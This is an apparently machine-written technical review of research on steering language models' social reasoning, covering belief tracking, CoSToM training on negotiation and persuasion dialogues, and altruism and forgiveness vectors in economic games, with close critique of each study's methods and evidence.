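Chulo and Joshi took readings at the question, after the right answer and after the wrong answer, so the two sets of numbers may come from different points. The paper does not explain why the sets differ, but they agree in direction. The creative probes as a group rose about as much as the emotional ones, so the results do not show an effect specific to emotion. The averages also cover all 1,000 items, including the 708 on which steering did not change whether the answer was right.

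Chulo and Joshi state in their abstract that emotional processing mediates the gain, meaning that steering produces the gain by changing emotional processing. Their evidence is a correlation between two effects of the same vector. They did not remove the emotion direction from the steered activations to see whether the gain disappeared, or add that direction alone to see whether it produced a gain.

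### A vector for the word "thinks"

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) showed with OLMo 2 7B Instruct that a vector can improve false-belief scores without improving belief tracking. They used 12 scenarios in which one character moves another's belongings. Each story ends with a phrase like "thinks the book is in the" or one like "goes to get the book from the", and the model supplies the place. They took the difference between the activations for these two wordings as a "think" vector. They built the vector for each scenario from the other eleven, so it carried no information about the story being tested.

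Adding this vector at layers 10 to 12 raised accuracy on false-belief stories with the "goes" wording and lowered it on the matching true-belief stories. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect on both. The vector pushed the model towards the original location whether or not the character had seen the move.

Even without steering, the word "thinks" biases the model toward treating a character's belief as false. At the end of pretraining, changing "goes" to "thinks" raised the 7B OLMo 2's score on false-belief stories from 4% to 56% and lowered its score on true-belief stories from 100% to 69%. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found the same bias in people and across a sample of 41 open-weight models, of which only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. A likely reason is that speakers tend to choose "thinks" over "knows"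 when a belief may be wrong.

Gemma's vectors come from right and wrong answers to the same belief question, so they are not simply "think" vectors. But half of their training triplets come from false-belief stories, where the right answer is always the outdated one, and the other half may not have fully cancelled out this pattern.

### What attention copies and where it looks

Attention scores earlier tokens to set how much weight each one gets, then copies content from them in proportion to those weights. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested which of these two steps a steering vector relies on. They steered refusal, a model's tendency to turn down a request, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

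One experiment ran the model twice for each new token. The first run had no steering and saved the attention weights. The second run added the steering vector but reused the saved weights, so the vector could not change which tokens the model attended to. Another version instead froze the content that attention copies from those tokens. Other versions removed only the vector's direct contribution to the copied content, or to the input of the feed-forward blocks.

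| What Cheng and colleagues blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Changes in where attention looks | 8.83% |
| All changes in what attention copies | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on what attention copies | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on the feed-forward parts | 45% |

The effects overlap, so they do not add up to 100%. Refusal steering depended much more on the information attention copied than on which tokens it attended to.

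The arithmetic of attention helps explain this. Suppose a head gives weight aₛ to each earlier token s, with state xₛ, and multiplies what it copies by a matrix W. If the experimenter has added αv at every token, the head's output is

Σₛ aₛ(xₛ + αv)W = Σₛ aₛxₛW + αvW

because the weights add up to 1. The last term is the same wherever the head looks. (Real models also rescale each state first, which changes the size of this term but not its direction.) In one head of Gemma 2 2B, this fixed term pushed the output towards words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition".

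*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a similar case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a vector for mathematical reasoning worked largely without attention. However, that vector was added at the second-last layer, where it could affect little of the model's attention. Cheng and colleagues steered in the middle of the network, but they studied only refusal and one layer per model. A model can refuse any request in much the same way, but to answer a question about Noor, it has to find the right milk in her story.

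### How Llama looks up a belief

The lookback that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B-Instruct depends on which parts of the text the model attends to. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the character and object labels alongside the drink they go with. When a question names a character and an object, attention uses their labels to find the matching drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink.

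Prakash and colleagues used activation patching to find an intermediate step in how the model answers. The original story's answer was "coffee", the second drink in that story. They replaced the state at the last token with the state from another story, whose answer was "tea", the first drink in that one. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither. At those layers, the state held a label meaning "first", and the model had not yet retrieved the corresponding word.

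If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookup. In layers 10 to 23, it marks the sentence about who sees whom. In layers 24 to 31, attention at the question tokens finds this mark and brings in information that lets the model treat Bob as knowing what Carla did.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct appears to answer BigToM's questions in a similar way. Patching between layers 33 and 51 could switch its answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". But the model represented the label for the right answer along different directions in the two datasets. A vector that shifts the label on one set of stories could therefore fail on another, even though the model performs the same steps.

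Prakash and colleagues traced the mechanism in models that already solved their task, which most smaller models failed. When the stories included sentences about who sees whom, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 92% correctly, Gemma-3-27B 39% and Llama-2-13B 12%. These stories also require the answer "unknown" when a character lacks information, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has no lookup. Prakash and colleagues did not test Gemma-3-4B.

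### Parts shared with other tasks

Belief tracking may also share parts of the model with other abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind uses the same units as pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. A unit here is one number in a layer's output. In 20 models, they identified units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, such as one about an out-of-date bus schedule. They then set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero.

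Tsvilodub and colleagues found that scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but most of the damage was not specific. Theory of mind scores dropped by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, only 0.06 more than when they deleted the same number of the least responsive units. They had also predicted that pragmatics scores would fall more than scores on basic language tests, but the data did not clearly support this. They call their evidence for shared units suggestive.

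Deleting the units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. This fits the lookback account, in which the model answers a question about belief by finding the right character, object and state, and emotion has no special role. The result also suggests that a vector strong enough to change how a model handles beliefs could affect how it follows ordinary facts in a story.

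### What one direction could repair

If a vector shifts the label at the last token towards "first", the model will output "oat milk" more often whether or not Noor saw the swap, which is the same bias towards the outdated answer. A repair has to make the answer depend more on what Noor saw.

A fixed vector carries no such information itself, but it could help the model use what is already in the story. A head scores an earlier token s by multiplying a query q from the current token with a key kₛ from the earlier one. Steering adds a fixed vector to both, αq′ to the query and αk′ to the key. Leaving aside rescaling and token positions, the new score is

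(q + αq′)·(kₛ + αk′) = q·kₛ + αq′·kₛ + terms that are the same for every s

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output, so only αq′·kₛ changes the head's attention weights. This term acts as a fixed bias toward certain kinds of token. If those tokens were the ones that state whether Noor saw the swap, the head would copy more of "sees" in one version and more of "does not see" in the other, so one vector could improve both answers.

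That route requires the attention weights to change, and such changes mattered little for refusal. It would be useful to repeat the freezing experiment on Llama-2-13B-chat, which improved on both versions of the BigToM stories. If its gains disappeared with the attention weights frozen, the vector would probably be improving the lookup. If they survived, the vector must work in some other way, for example by shifting a threshold, as in the invented Noor's milk example. Either kind of repair requires that the model already represent what the character saw, so adding a single direction is unlikely to help a model that doesn't.

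## Training early layers for negotiation and persuasion

CoSToM, which Li and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, trains the early layers of a model on dialogues labelled with the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this training could in principle teach a model to represent things it did not represent before. Li and colleagues call it activation steering because it aims to improve the activations those layers produce, but it is a form of fine-tuning, since it changes the model's weights and adds no fixed vector. Judges gave higher scores to the dialogue turns CoSToM produced, but the evidence that models do their social reasoning in early layers is much weaker.

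### The dialogues

In NegotiationToM, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood, and each camper gives the items a high, medium or low priority. The labels for each turn record what each speaker wants, what each believes the other wants, and what each is trying to do, such as build rapport or describe a need. For example, after a speaker mentions drinking a lot of water, the label for that speaker's desires is "water: high", with the other two priorities not yet given. People can disagree about the right labels. *Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar method, cites a human score of only 44% for getting all three kinds of label right.

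PersuasiveToM has the same kinds of labels for persuasion dialogues, such as one about buying an electric violin. Li and colleagues trained on 1,335 negotiation examples and kept 711 for testing; for persuasion, they trained on 10,355 and kept 2,222.

### One copy reads and the other answers

CoSToM uses two copies of the same model, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first copy, the encoder, processes the dialogue. CoSToM then patches the encoder's activations at one layer into the second copy, the decoder. The decoder receives a question, such as what each camper's priorities are, but not the text of the dialogue, so its only information about the conversation comes from the patched activations.

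This arrangement comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, who trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about another copy's activations, such as which persona the model had adopted. CoSToM reverses the roles in training. Its decoder stays frozen, and the encoder learns to produce activations from which the decoder can answer correctly. The method has three stages:

1. *Tracing.* With both copies untrained, patch activations from different encoder layers and record how often the decoder answers correctly.
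2. *Training.* Choose a layer ℓ that did well, and train the encoder's layers up to ℓ to make the decoder's answers more accurate.
3. *Writing.* Give the decoder an instruction to write the next turn of the dialogue instead of a question, and patch in the trained encoder's activations.

If h is the patched activation, q the question and y the correct answer, training minimises

L = −log P(y | h, q)

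This loss is small when the decoder gives the right answer a high probability. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affected the loss, working backwards through the frozen decoder, across the patch and into the encoder. It then updates only the LoRA adapters in the encoder's early layers.

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices, B and A. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, the layer computes

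W′x = Wx + 2BAx

The added term depends on the input x, unlike the term αv in ordinary steering, so an adapter could respond differently to a camper who needs firewood and one who has plenty. Pan and colleagues use a similar training signal to control a model's behaviour and describe their method as changing weights rather than activations, a description that also fits CoSToM.

### Why the early layers score well

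Li and colleagues conclude from the tracing stage that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, especially layers 0 to 3. They report six accuracy scores per layer, one each for the beliefs, desires and intentions of both speakers. The table gives the average of the six as a percentage. They do not define the "Base" row, but it probably gives the same model's accuracy when it receives the dialogue as ordinary text.

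| Encoder layer | Llama-3-8B, negotiation | Qwen2.5-7B, negotiation | Llama-3-8B, persuasion | Qwen2.5-7B, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27 | 23 | 60 | 77 |
| 0 | 24 | 26 | 60 | 75 |
| 2 | 26 | 27 | 60 | 74 |
| 6 | 24 | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| 10 | 12 | 19 | 47 | 61 |
| 15 | 7 | 18 | 24 | 54 |
| 24 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 51 |

At layer 0, the first layer, the model has barely begun to combine words, so its activations probably don't contain a conclusion about who wants firewood. They still resemble the word-by-word input a model normally starts from, so the decoder may process them as if it were reading the dialogue and do all the inference itself. That would explain why layers 0 and 2 score about as well as the Base row.

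This explanation assumes that the activations enter at or near the decoder's first layer. Li and colleagues do not specify the layer in their paper, and in their code's documentation they list a "layer_to_write" setting without giving its value. The layer is most likely 0, because the code builds on LatentQA, in which Pan and colleagues read from layer 15 and write to layer 0.

If so, the tracing differs from ordinary activation patching, which replaces an activation with its counterpart from the same layer. An activation moved from layer 24 to layer 0 is unlike anything the model normally processes there. A low score could then mean either that layer 24 contains no social information or that the decoder cannot extract it at layer 0.

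Pan and colleagues regard this mismatch as a known weakness of untrained decoders, and they trained theirs partly to overcome it. On six tests of extracting facts from activations, their trained decoder beat an untrained one by an average of 38 percentage points. On questions about a country's currency, for example, the trained decoder scored 87% and the untrained one scored 24%.

Jafari and colleagues used the same approach on Llama-3-8B, so their results give a better idea of what information its deep layers contain. They trained decoders to recover campers' priorities from CaSiNo, a set of camping negotiations, and the prices buyers and sellers had in mind when bargaining over second-hand goods. For prices, they report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

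| Layer read | First camper's priorities | Second camper's priorities | Seller's price (R²) | Buyer's price (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 55% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 62% | 70% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 43% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Layer 25 still holds information about the dialogue, since a trained decoder recovered the prices from it almost perfectly. Priorities were harder to recover there than at layer 15, so some of the decline in CoSToM's tracing may be real, but most of it probably comes from a decoder that had never been trained to decode deep activations.

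Li and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the decoder. They trained probes directly on the activations and again found the labels most accessible in the early layers. But the linear probes that Jafari and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B did slightly better at layer 25 than at layer 5. Those probes are weak evidence, however, because most scored close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six possible orders of three items.

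Li and colleagues do not report two checks that would help settle the question. The first is to patch each activation into the decoder at the layer it came from, which would remove the mismatch. The second is to trace a question unrelated to mental states, such as which item the first speaker mentioned first. If accuracy on that question also collapsed after layer 6, the pattern would not be specific to social reasoning.

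They also see signs of a developmental sequence in Llama-3-8B, which they compare to stages in human cognition. For the persuader, accuracy peaks at layer 2 for beliefs, layer 4 for desires and layer 6 for intentions. But this sequence is probably noise. The peaks are small, with accuracy on beliefs at 60.98% at layer 2 and 60.16% at layer 0. For the person being persuaded, all three peaks are at layer 0, and the order is different again in Qwen2.5-7B.

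Training the early layers may still be sensible, even if social reasoning happens in other layers. If the frozen decoder can only use activations that resemble its normal input, it is easiest to influence through the early layers.

### From 2.39% to 51.48%

Training had its largest effect on the deep layers. When the decoder read layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, its accuracy on the first camper's desires rose from 2.39% before training to 51.48% after. Li and colleagues describe this as rescuing a collapsed representation. A simpler explanation is that the encoder learned to represent information at layer 24 in a form the decoder could read.

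The starting figure of 2.39% also makes the gain look larger than it is. The untrained model scored 40.79% on the same question when the decoder read layer 2, and 39.80% in the Base row. Training improved on those scores by about 11 points, which is a real gain but not unusual for training on labelled examples. Jafari and colleagues reached 50.2% on desires with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on NegotiationToM, although they divided the data differently and may have scored the answers differently.

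Li and colleagues also do not say whether their plot of accuracy after training at every layer comes from one trained encoder or a separate one for each layer. The code saves each training run in a folder named after the layer it reads, so separate runs are possible. A high score at layer 24 would be less surprising if they trained a separate encoder to make that layer readable than if training at layer 2 produced the score.

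The other headline gain is in persuasion, where training at layer 2 of Llama-3-8B raised accuracy on the persuader's desire from 51.03% to 99.23%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.45% on the same question without training, so the question is evidently easy for a model of this size. Llama-3-8B's low starting score may have had more to do with how it worded its answers than with what it understood, and training on correct answers teaches both wording and understanding.

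### Scores for the next turn

The more important test is whether the trained encoder improves dialogue, because writing a turn is a different task from the one it trained on. Li and colleagues had each method write the next turn for 100 negotiation dialogues and 200 persuasion dialogues. A quarter of the 300 dialogues came from the beginning of a conversation, half from the middle and a quarter from the end. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and three graduate students then scored each reply from 0 to 1 on theory of mind, coherence and strategy. The students did not know which method wrote each reply.

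The table gives Llama-3-8B's theory-of-mind scores on negotiation. In MindDial, an existing method, the model writes down what its partner believes, wants and intends, then uses those notes to reply.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.165 |
| MindDial, by prompting | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.405 | 0.348 | 0.360 |
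| Full-layer LoRA | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.310 |
| LatentQA | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| CoSToM | 0.499 | 0.467 | 0.485 |

CoSToM had the highest theory-of-mind score with all three judges, for both models and on both tasks. On persuasion, the human judges gave Llama-3-8B 0.165 without treatment, 0.485 with full-layer LoRA and 0.715 with CoSToM. The sixfold improvement on negotiation that Li and colleagues highlight comes from the Llama judge alone. With GPT-5.1 and the human judges, the score rose a little under threefold.

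Full-layer LoRA, which trains adapters throughout the network, is the comparison that matters most for the claim that early layers are special. With two models, two tasks, three judges and three measures, there are 36 scores on which to compare the methods, and CoSToM wins 33. The exceptions all involve Llama-3-8B with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Task and measure | Full-layer LoRA | CoSToM |
|---|---|---|
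| Negotiation, coherence | 0.542 | 0.524 |
| Negotiation, strategy | 0.576 | 0.571 |
| Persuasion, coherence | 0.864 | 0.807 |

The two negotiation differences are too small to mean much with 100 dialogues. The same caution applies to some of CoSToM's wins, such as its lead of 0.595 to 0.560 on negotiation strategy with human judges. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. One set of baseline scores also looks like a copying mistake, because fine-tuned MindDial has exactly the same three persuasion scores for Llama-3-8B as for Qwen2.5-7B when Llama-3.3-70B is the judge.

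It is unclear exactly what full-layer LoRA was. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe adapters in the encoder's early layers and in every layer of the decoder, which implies two copies of the model. In the appendix, they list it among the single-model methods, which receive the dialogue as text. If it was a single model, CoSToM differs from it both in which layers are trained and in how the dialogue reaches the model that writes the reply. They did not include a two-copy system with an untrained encoder, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from training.

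Every trained method in the comparison learned from questions about mental states, not from examples of good replies. The results therefore don't show how CoSToM would compare with a model fine-tuned on the human turns in these dialogues.

### What the judges were told to reward

Under the scoring guide, a negotiation reply gets the top score for theory of mind only if it states an accurate inference explicitly, for example with "You believe that..." A reply that only implies an accurate inference gets 0.8, and one with no psychological phrasing gets 0.

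Suppose a camper says her grandmother gets cold at night, and the model replies, "Take all three firewood, and I'll have the water." The offer shows that the model understood her need, but it could score 0 under the guide. Adding "I understand that you're worried about staying warm" would raise the score without improving the offer. CoSToM's training could easily encourage such phrases, because it rewards activations that let a decoder state beliefs, desires and intentions.

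The scores fit this concern. Averaged over both models and both tasks, the human judges put CoSToM 0.26 above full-layer LoRA on theory of mind, but only 0.10 above it on strategy and 0.08 on coherence. The human judges cannot independently check style, because they used the same guide as the language models. They agreed well with one another, but that shows only that they applied the guide consistently.

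Style probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The human judges' strategy score for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.460 in the untreated model to 0.595 on negotiation, and from 0.310 to 0.740 on persuasion. Some of the baseline replies also contained plain errors. In a dialogue where Bob tries to sell Alice on electric violins, the untreated Qwen2.5-7B addressed its reply to Bob, and the LatentQA version started discussing electric guitars. The CoSToM version addressed Alice, acknowledged that violinists feel attached to wooden instruments, and mentioned a friend who plays classical violin. The model presumably invented the friend, although the persuasion guide rewards emotional storytelling.

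The test also doesn't cover the problem that motivated CoSToM. The model offers water to a partner who wants firewood only when the prompt doesn't mention the partner's mental state, but the negotiation prompt that Li and colleagues print for the experiment already tells the model to consider the other agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. To show that CoSToM makes such reminders unnecessary, they would need to repeat the comparison with a neutral prompt.

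Each reply was a single turn in a dialogue that people had already written. Nobody answered it, so the test couldn't show whether it would lead to a deal or persuade anyone. A reply that a judge considers good strategy might still lead to a poor bargain later, especially if the partner starts to exploit the model's sympathetic tone. A more direct test would have two models negotiate to the end and measure the value of the packages each one gets.

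Li and colleagues say that their method preserves the integrity of the model, but they report no test of general ability. The frozen decoder offers some protection, since anyone can still use it without the encoder for other work. It is unknown whether the trained encoder loses details of a dialogue that are unrelated to mental states.

### Steering towards a stated belief

Unlike CoSToM, the method of Jafari and colleagues lets the experimenter choose what the model should believe, want or intend. They trained a decoder to read these states from layer 15 of a Llama 3 model. They then chose a statement, such as "The assistant believes water would have a high priority for the user", and adjusted the weights in layers 0 to 15 until the decoder gave that answer. The adjusted model wrote the next turn without using a second copy of the model.

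Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) showed o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two replies, one from the adjusted model and one from the original, and asked which better captured what the human speaker had written. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. The adjusted model won 67% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 63% with 8 billion. These figures appear in the preprint, *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, and in the results section of the published paper, but the published abstract swaps them.

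The comparison gave the adjusted model an advantage, most clearly in the experiments on intentions. If the human's next turn was labelled "show empathy", Jafari and colleagues steered the model towards showing empathy and then asked which reply was more like that turn. The steering gave the adjusted model a hint about the answer that the original model lacked. A fairer comparison would include the same hint in the original model's prompt.

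The adjusted model may also do better partly because it stays in character. In one example, the original model tells a fellow camper that it is a digital assistant without physical needs, while the adjusted model talks about looking forward to the trip. But the adjusted model sometimes pursued the chosen intention so strongly that it ignored the rest of the conversation. Jafari and colleagues say that good results depended heavily on the training settings and that human judges would have been more reliable.

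CoSToM avoids the unfair hint because its encoder receives only the dialogue while generating text. But the experiments don't show that it improves on the earlier method, because the LatentQA baseline works differently from the original. In the baseline, which Li and colleagues attribute to Jafari and colleagues, a decoder learns to answer questions about mental states and then writes the dialogue. In the original work, the decoder only guided the training, and the adjusted model wrote the dialogue. This difference may explain the baseline's poor results. In the Llama-3-8B negotiation test, human judges gave it 0.340 for coherence, compared with 0.430 for the untreated model.

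## Generosity and forgiveness in economic games

In the CoSToM experiments, a reply could score higher through its phrasing alone. Economic games leave less room for this, because the model has to name a sum of money or choose between two actions. In 2026, two research groups reported that steering changed these sums substantially in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One group also found that steering a model towards forgiveness made its replies more forgiving but its choices in several games less forgiving. Neither group showed that steering helped a model work out what the other player thinks or wants.

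### What a sum of money measures

Most of the experiments use the Dictator Game, usually with $100 to divide, or one of two games in which the other player does have a say:

- In the *Ultimatum Game*, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing.
- In the *Trust Game*, an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return.

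Economists infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten open-weight models. The paper favors the Dictator Game over the Ultimatum Game because an Ultimatum offer also depends on what the proposer expects the other player to reject. A proposer might offer $45 out of fairness, or only to avoid a rejection that would leave them with nothing.

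A formula that they take from the economists Fehr and Schmidt makes the difference clearer. If a dictator gives away a share p of the money, the value of that choice to the dictator is

v(p) = (1 − p) − g·max(1 − 2p, 0) − e·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here g is the dislike of having more than the other player, and e is the dislike of having less. Until the split is even, each extra dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and reduces the inequality by two dollars. The dictator therefore does best by giving nothing if g is below ½ and half if g is above ½. A small change in g around ½ can switch the gift from $0 to $50. An average gift of $15 could come from a model that gives $50 in 30% of runs and nothing in the rest.

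In the Ultimatum Game, the value becomes q(p)·v(p), where q(p) is the chance that the other player accepts. Steering could raise an offer by changing the preference g or by changing the model's estimate of q, which is a belief about the other player.

The amount a model gives can still be a misleading measure of its generosity if the model has misunderstood the game. In one of Cook and colleagues' Dictator Games, Phi 4 (14 billion parameters) justified giving 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. But Phi 4 didn't need its offer to be accepted, because it would have kept the whole pot after a refusal. Its choice may have been based more on what it had learned about the Ultimatum Game than on generosity. Wording also affects how much models give. When Cook and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, several models moved towards giving nothing. *Benevolent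 Dictators?* (2025) likewise reports that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect a model's decisions.

### A generous prompt and a selfish one

Zhang and colleagues started with two prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed in one word. One told the model it was a "generous decision maker" and the other a "selfish" one. Both asked it to divide $100 and reply with only a whole number. A neutral prompt left out the adjective.

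The researchers calculated the gift from the probabilities of the next token instead of from a single reply. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged these amounts, weighted by probability. For example, if the only valid amounts were "50" with probability 0.6 and "0" with probability 0.2, the gift would be $37.50.

On average, the model gave away 46.4% of the money under the neutral prompt, 49.1% under the generous one and 22.1% under the selfish one. People give about 28% on average. The word "generous" barely changed how much the model gave, so most of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts came from "selfish". The model also seems to treat "generous" as meaning an even split, since its average gift under that prompt was just below half.

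To find where the two prompts differed internally, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits an activation into a large number of features, most of them inactive on any given text. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers can often tell from its behaviour what it responds to. If δ is the difference between the activations for the generous and selfish prompts at one layer, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the feature's score is

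Aᵢ = δ·dᵢ

A large positive or negative score means the feature accounts for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation on eight variations of the prompts, with other sums of money and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They dropped any feature whose score changed sign and kept the 2,048 with the largest scores, out of roughly 8.4 million across the model's 32 layers. These features were most common in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

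### Patching the features

Zhang and colleagues then ran the model on the selfish prompt but gave these features the values they had under the generous prompt. The gifts moved towards those made under the generous prompt. Using the selfish prompt's values under the generous prompt lowered the gifts. This shows that the features affect how much the model gives.

They also sorted the features by the kind of text that activates them. "System 1" features were relatively more active on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and "System 2" features on tasks that take several steps, such as school maths problems. Patching the 655 features in these two groups had nearly the full effect, while patching the other 1,393 had little. Under the generous prompt, patching the System 2 features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the System 1 features and 0.6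 for a random set of the other features.

Most of the features associated with fairness were labelled System 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may resemble accounts of human altruism in which people override a selfish impulse, but they caution that the labels don't establish human-like processes. A more mundane explanation is that maths problems are full of numbers and division, so a feature for splitting things equally would be active on them whether or not it was involved in deliberating about fairness.

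The feature labels raise a related problem. They labelled each feature by the output tokens it makes more likely, counting "0" and "zero" as signs of self-interest and "50" and "split" as signs of fairness. One feature at layer 28 promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero", and one at layer 23 promotes "split", "50" and "Split". But 0 and 50 are also the two most obvious answers to the question, so changing these features could change the answer without making the model any more or less altruistic.

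### From the Dictator Game to other games

Zhang and colleagues then turned the 655 features into steering vectors. For each layer l, the vector is

fₗ = Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ

where Δfᵢ is how much more active feature i is under the generous prompt than under the selfish one. They added αfₗ to the residual stream at the intermediate layers, leaving out the first and last. With the neutral prompt, positive values of α moved gifts towards an even split and negative values moved them towards zero.

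The same vectors worked in games that were not used to build them. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game and contributions to a shared fund in the Public Goods Game.

However, increased generosity alone does not explain the results. When the model played the responder in the Ultimatum Game, positive steering raised the smallest offer it would accept. A generous responder has no reason to raise its minimum, because rejecting a low offer leaves the other player with nothing. Either a demand for fair treatment or a tendency to answer with a number closer to 50 would explain the increase.

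Inequality aversion explains the Trust Game results even less well. If the investor sends $25 of $100, both players have $75 after the transfer is tripled. At the steered level of $43.20, the investor keeps $56.80 and the partner has $129.60, so the investor ends up behind unless the partner sends enough back. Steering may have made the model more trusting, or more willing to end up with less. It may also have pushed the model towards sending about half, which equalises the payoffs in the Dictator Game but not in the Trust Game.

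The Public Goods Game is some evidence that the vectors do more than promote the token "50", because each player has just $20 to contribute. The vectors could still create a general preference for halves.

As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vectors to three reasoning questions with numerical answers, including one about the price of a bat and a ball. The answers hardly changed, so steering does not simply push all numbers up or down. But the right answers are 1, 5 and 7, and neither 0 nor 50 is a plausible wrong answer to any of the questions. A better control would be a decision that affects nobody else but for which 0 and 50 are natural answers. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks, one about putting money into a risky asset and one about saving it for a year. However, they chose these tasks because attitudes to risk and time may be related to altruism, not as controls,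 and they plot the results without discussing them.

### A vector built from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built their steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B from longer texts unrelated to the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the self-interested answer scored below 50. They then computed the vector from these pairs as in CAA.

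| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Source of the vector | Two Dictator Game prompts, one word apart | Answers to 50 moral dilemmas |
| Where they added it | Intermediate layers, one vector for each | Layer 20 of 28 |
| Reply | A number | A decision with a short justification |
| Unsteered gift in the Dictator Game | 46.4% | $15 of $100 |
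| Effect of negative steering | Less giving | Slightly less, then more |

Steering at layer 20 raised Qwen's average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Aversion to inequality can't explain an average above $50, because a dictator with that motive never gives more than half. Steering also changed the wording of the replies. "Utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply with strong negative steering and almost never with strong positive steering, while "kind" showed the opposite pattern.

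The method carries over from moral dilemmas to decisions about money. In this respect, it is more convincing than the Llama vectors, which came from the Dictator Game itself and consisted partly of features for the game's likely answers.

### Why steering down sometimes raised offers

Negative steering made Qwen slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. With stronger negative steering, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, so moving away from one does not lead to the other.

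Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) offer another explanation in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They argue that positive steering amplifies a process that is already active, while negative steering can only suppress it. This could explain a weak negative effect but not higher offers. It also fits poorly with their own experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which negative steering had the larger effect. A strength of −5 cut the probability of cooperating from 0.39 to 0.005, while +5 raised it only to 0.51.

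The models' starting points probably explain part of the difference. Qwen gave only $15 without steering, and telling it to be selfish produced much the same replies as giving it no instruction, so it had little room to become more selfish. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started close to an even split, so the amount it gave could drop much more.

Damage to the model may explain the rest. At high strengths in either direction, Qwen's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, its replies became more alike, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. A model that chose amounts at random would give $50 on average, which would look generous next to $15. But offers began to rise at strengths where Sun and Zhang still considered the replies usable, so incoherence may not fully explain the increase.

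### Sounding forgiving without acting on it

Sun and Zhang built a second vector in the same way, from answers that encouraged second chances and answers that encouraged caution after a betrayal. They tested it on eight situations at strengths from −3 to 3. In one, the partner in a Trust Game had kept all the money. In another, a player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15.

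With positive steering, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave higher forgiveness ratings in every game, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Games, the punishment game and a game about choosing a partner. The written replies from the Trust Game suggest why. Without steering, the model's replies tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and mention what the model could gain by investing. With strong steering, the model sent a cautious sum of around $30 as a first step and wrote about rebuilding confidence, language that the judge rated as highly forgiving.

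The gap was smaller with the altruism vector. In a game where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, ratings tripled as steering strength went from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only 50%.

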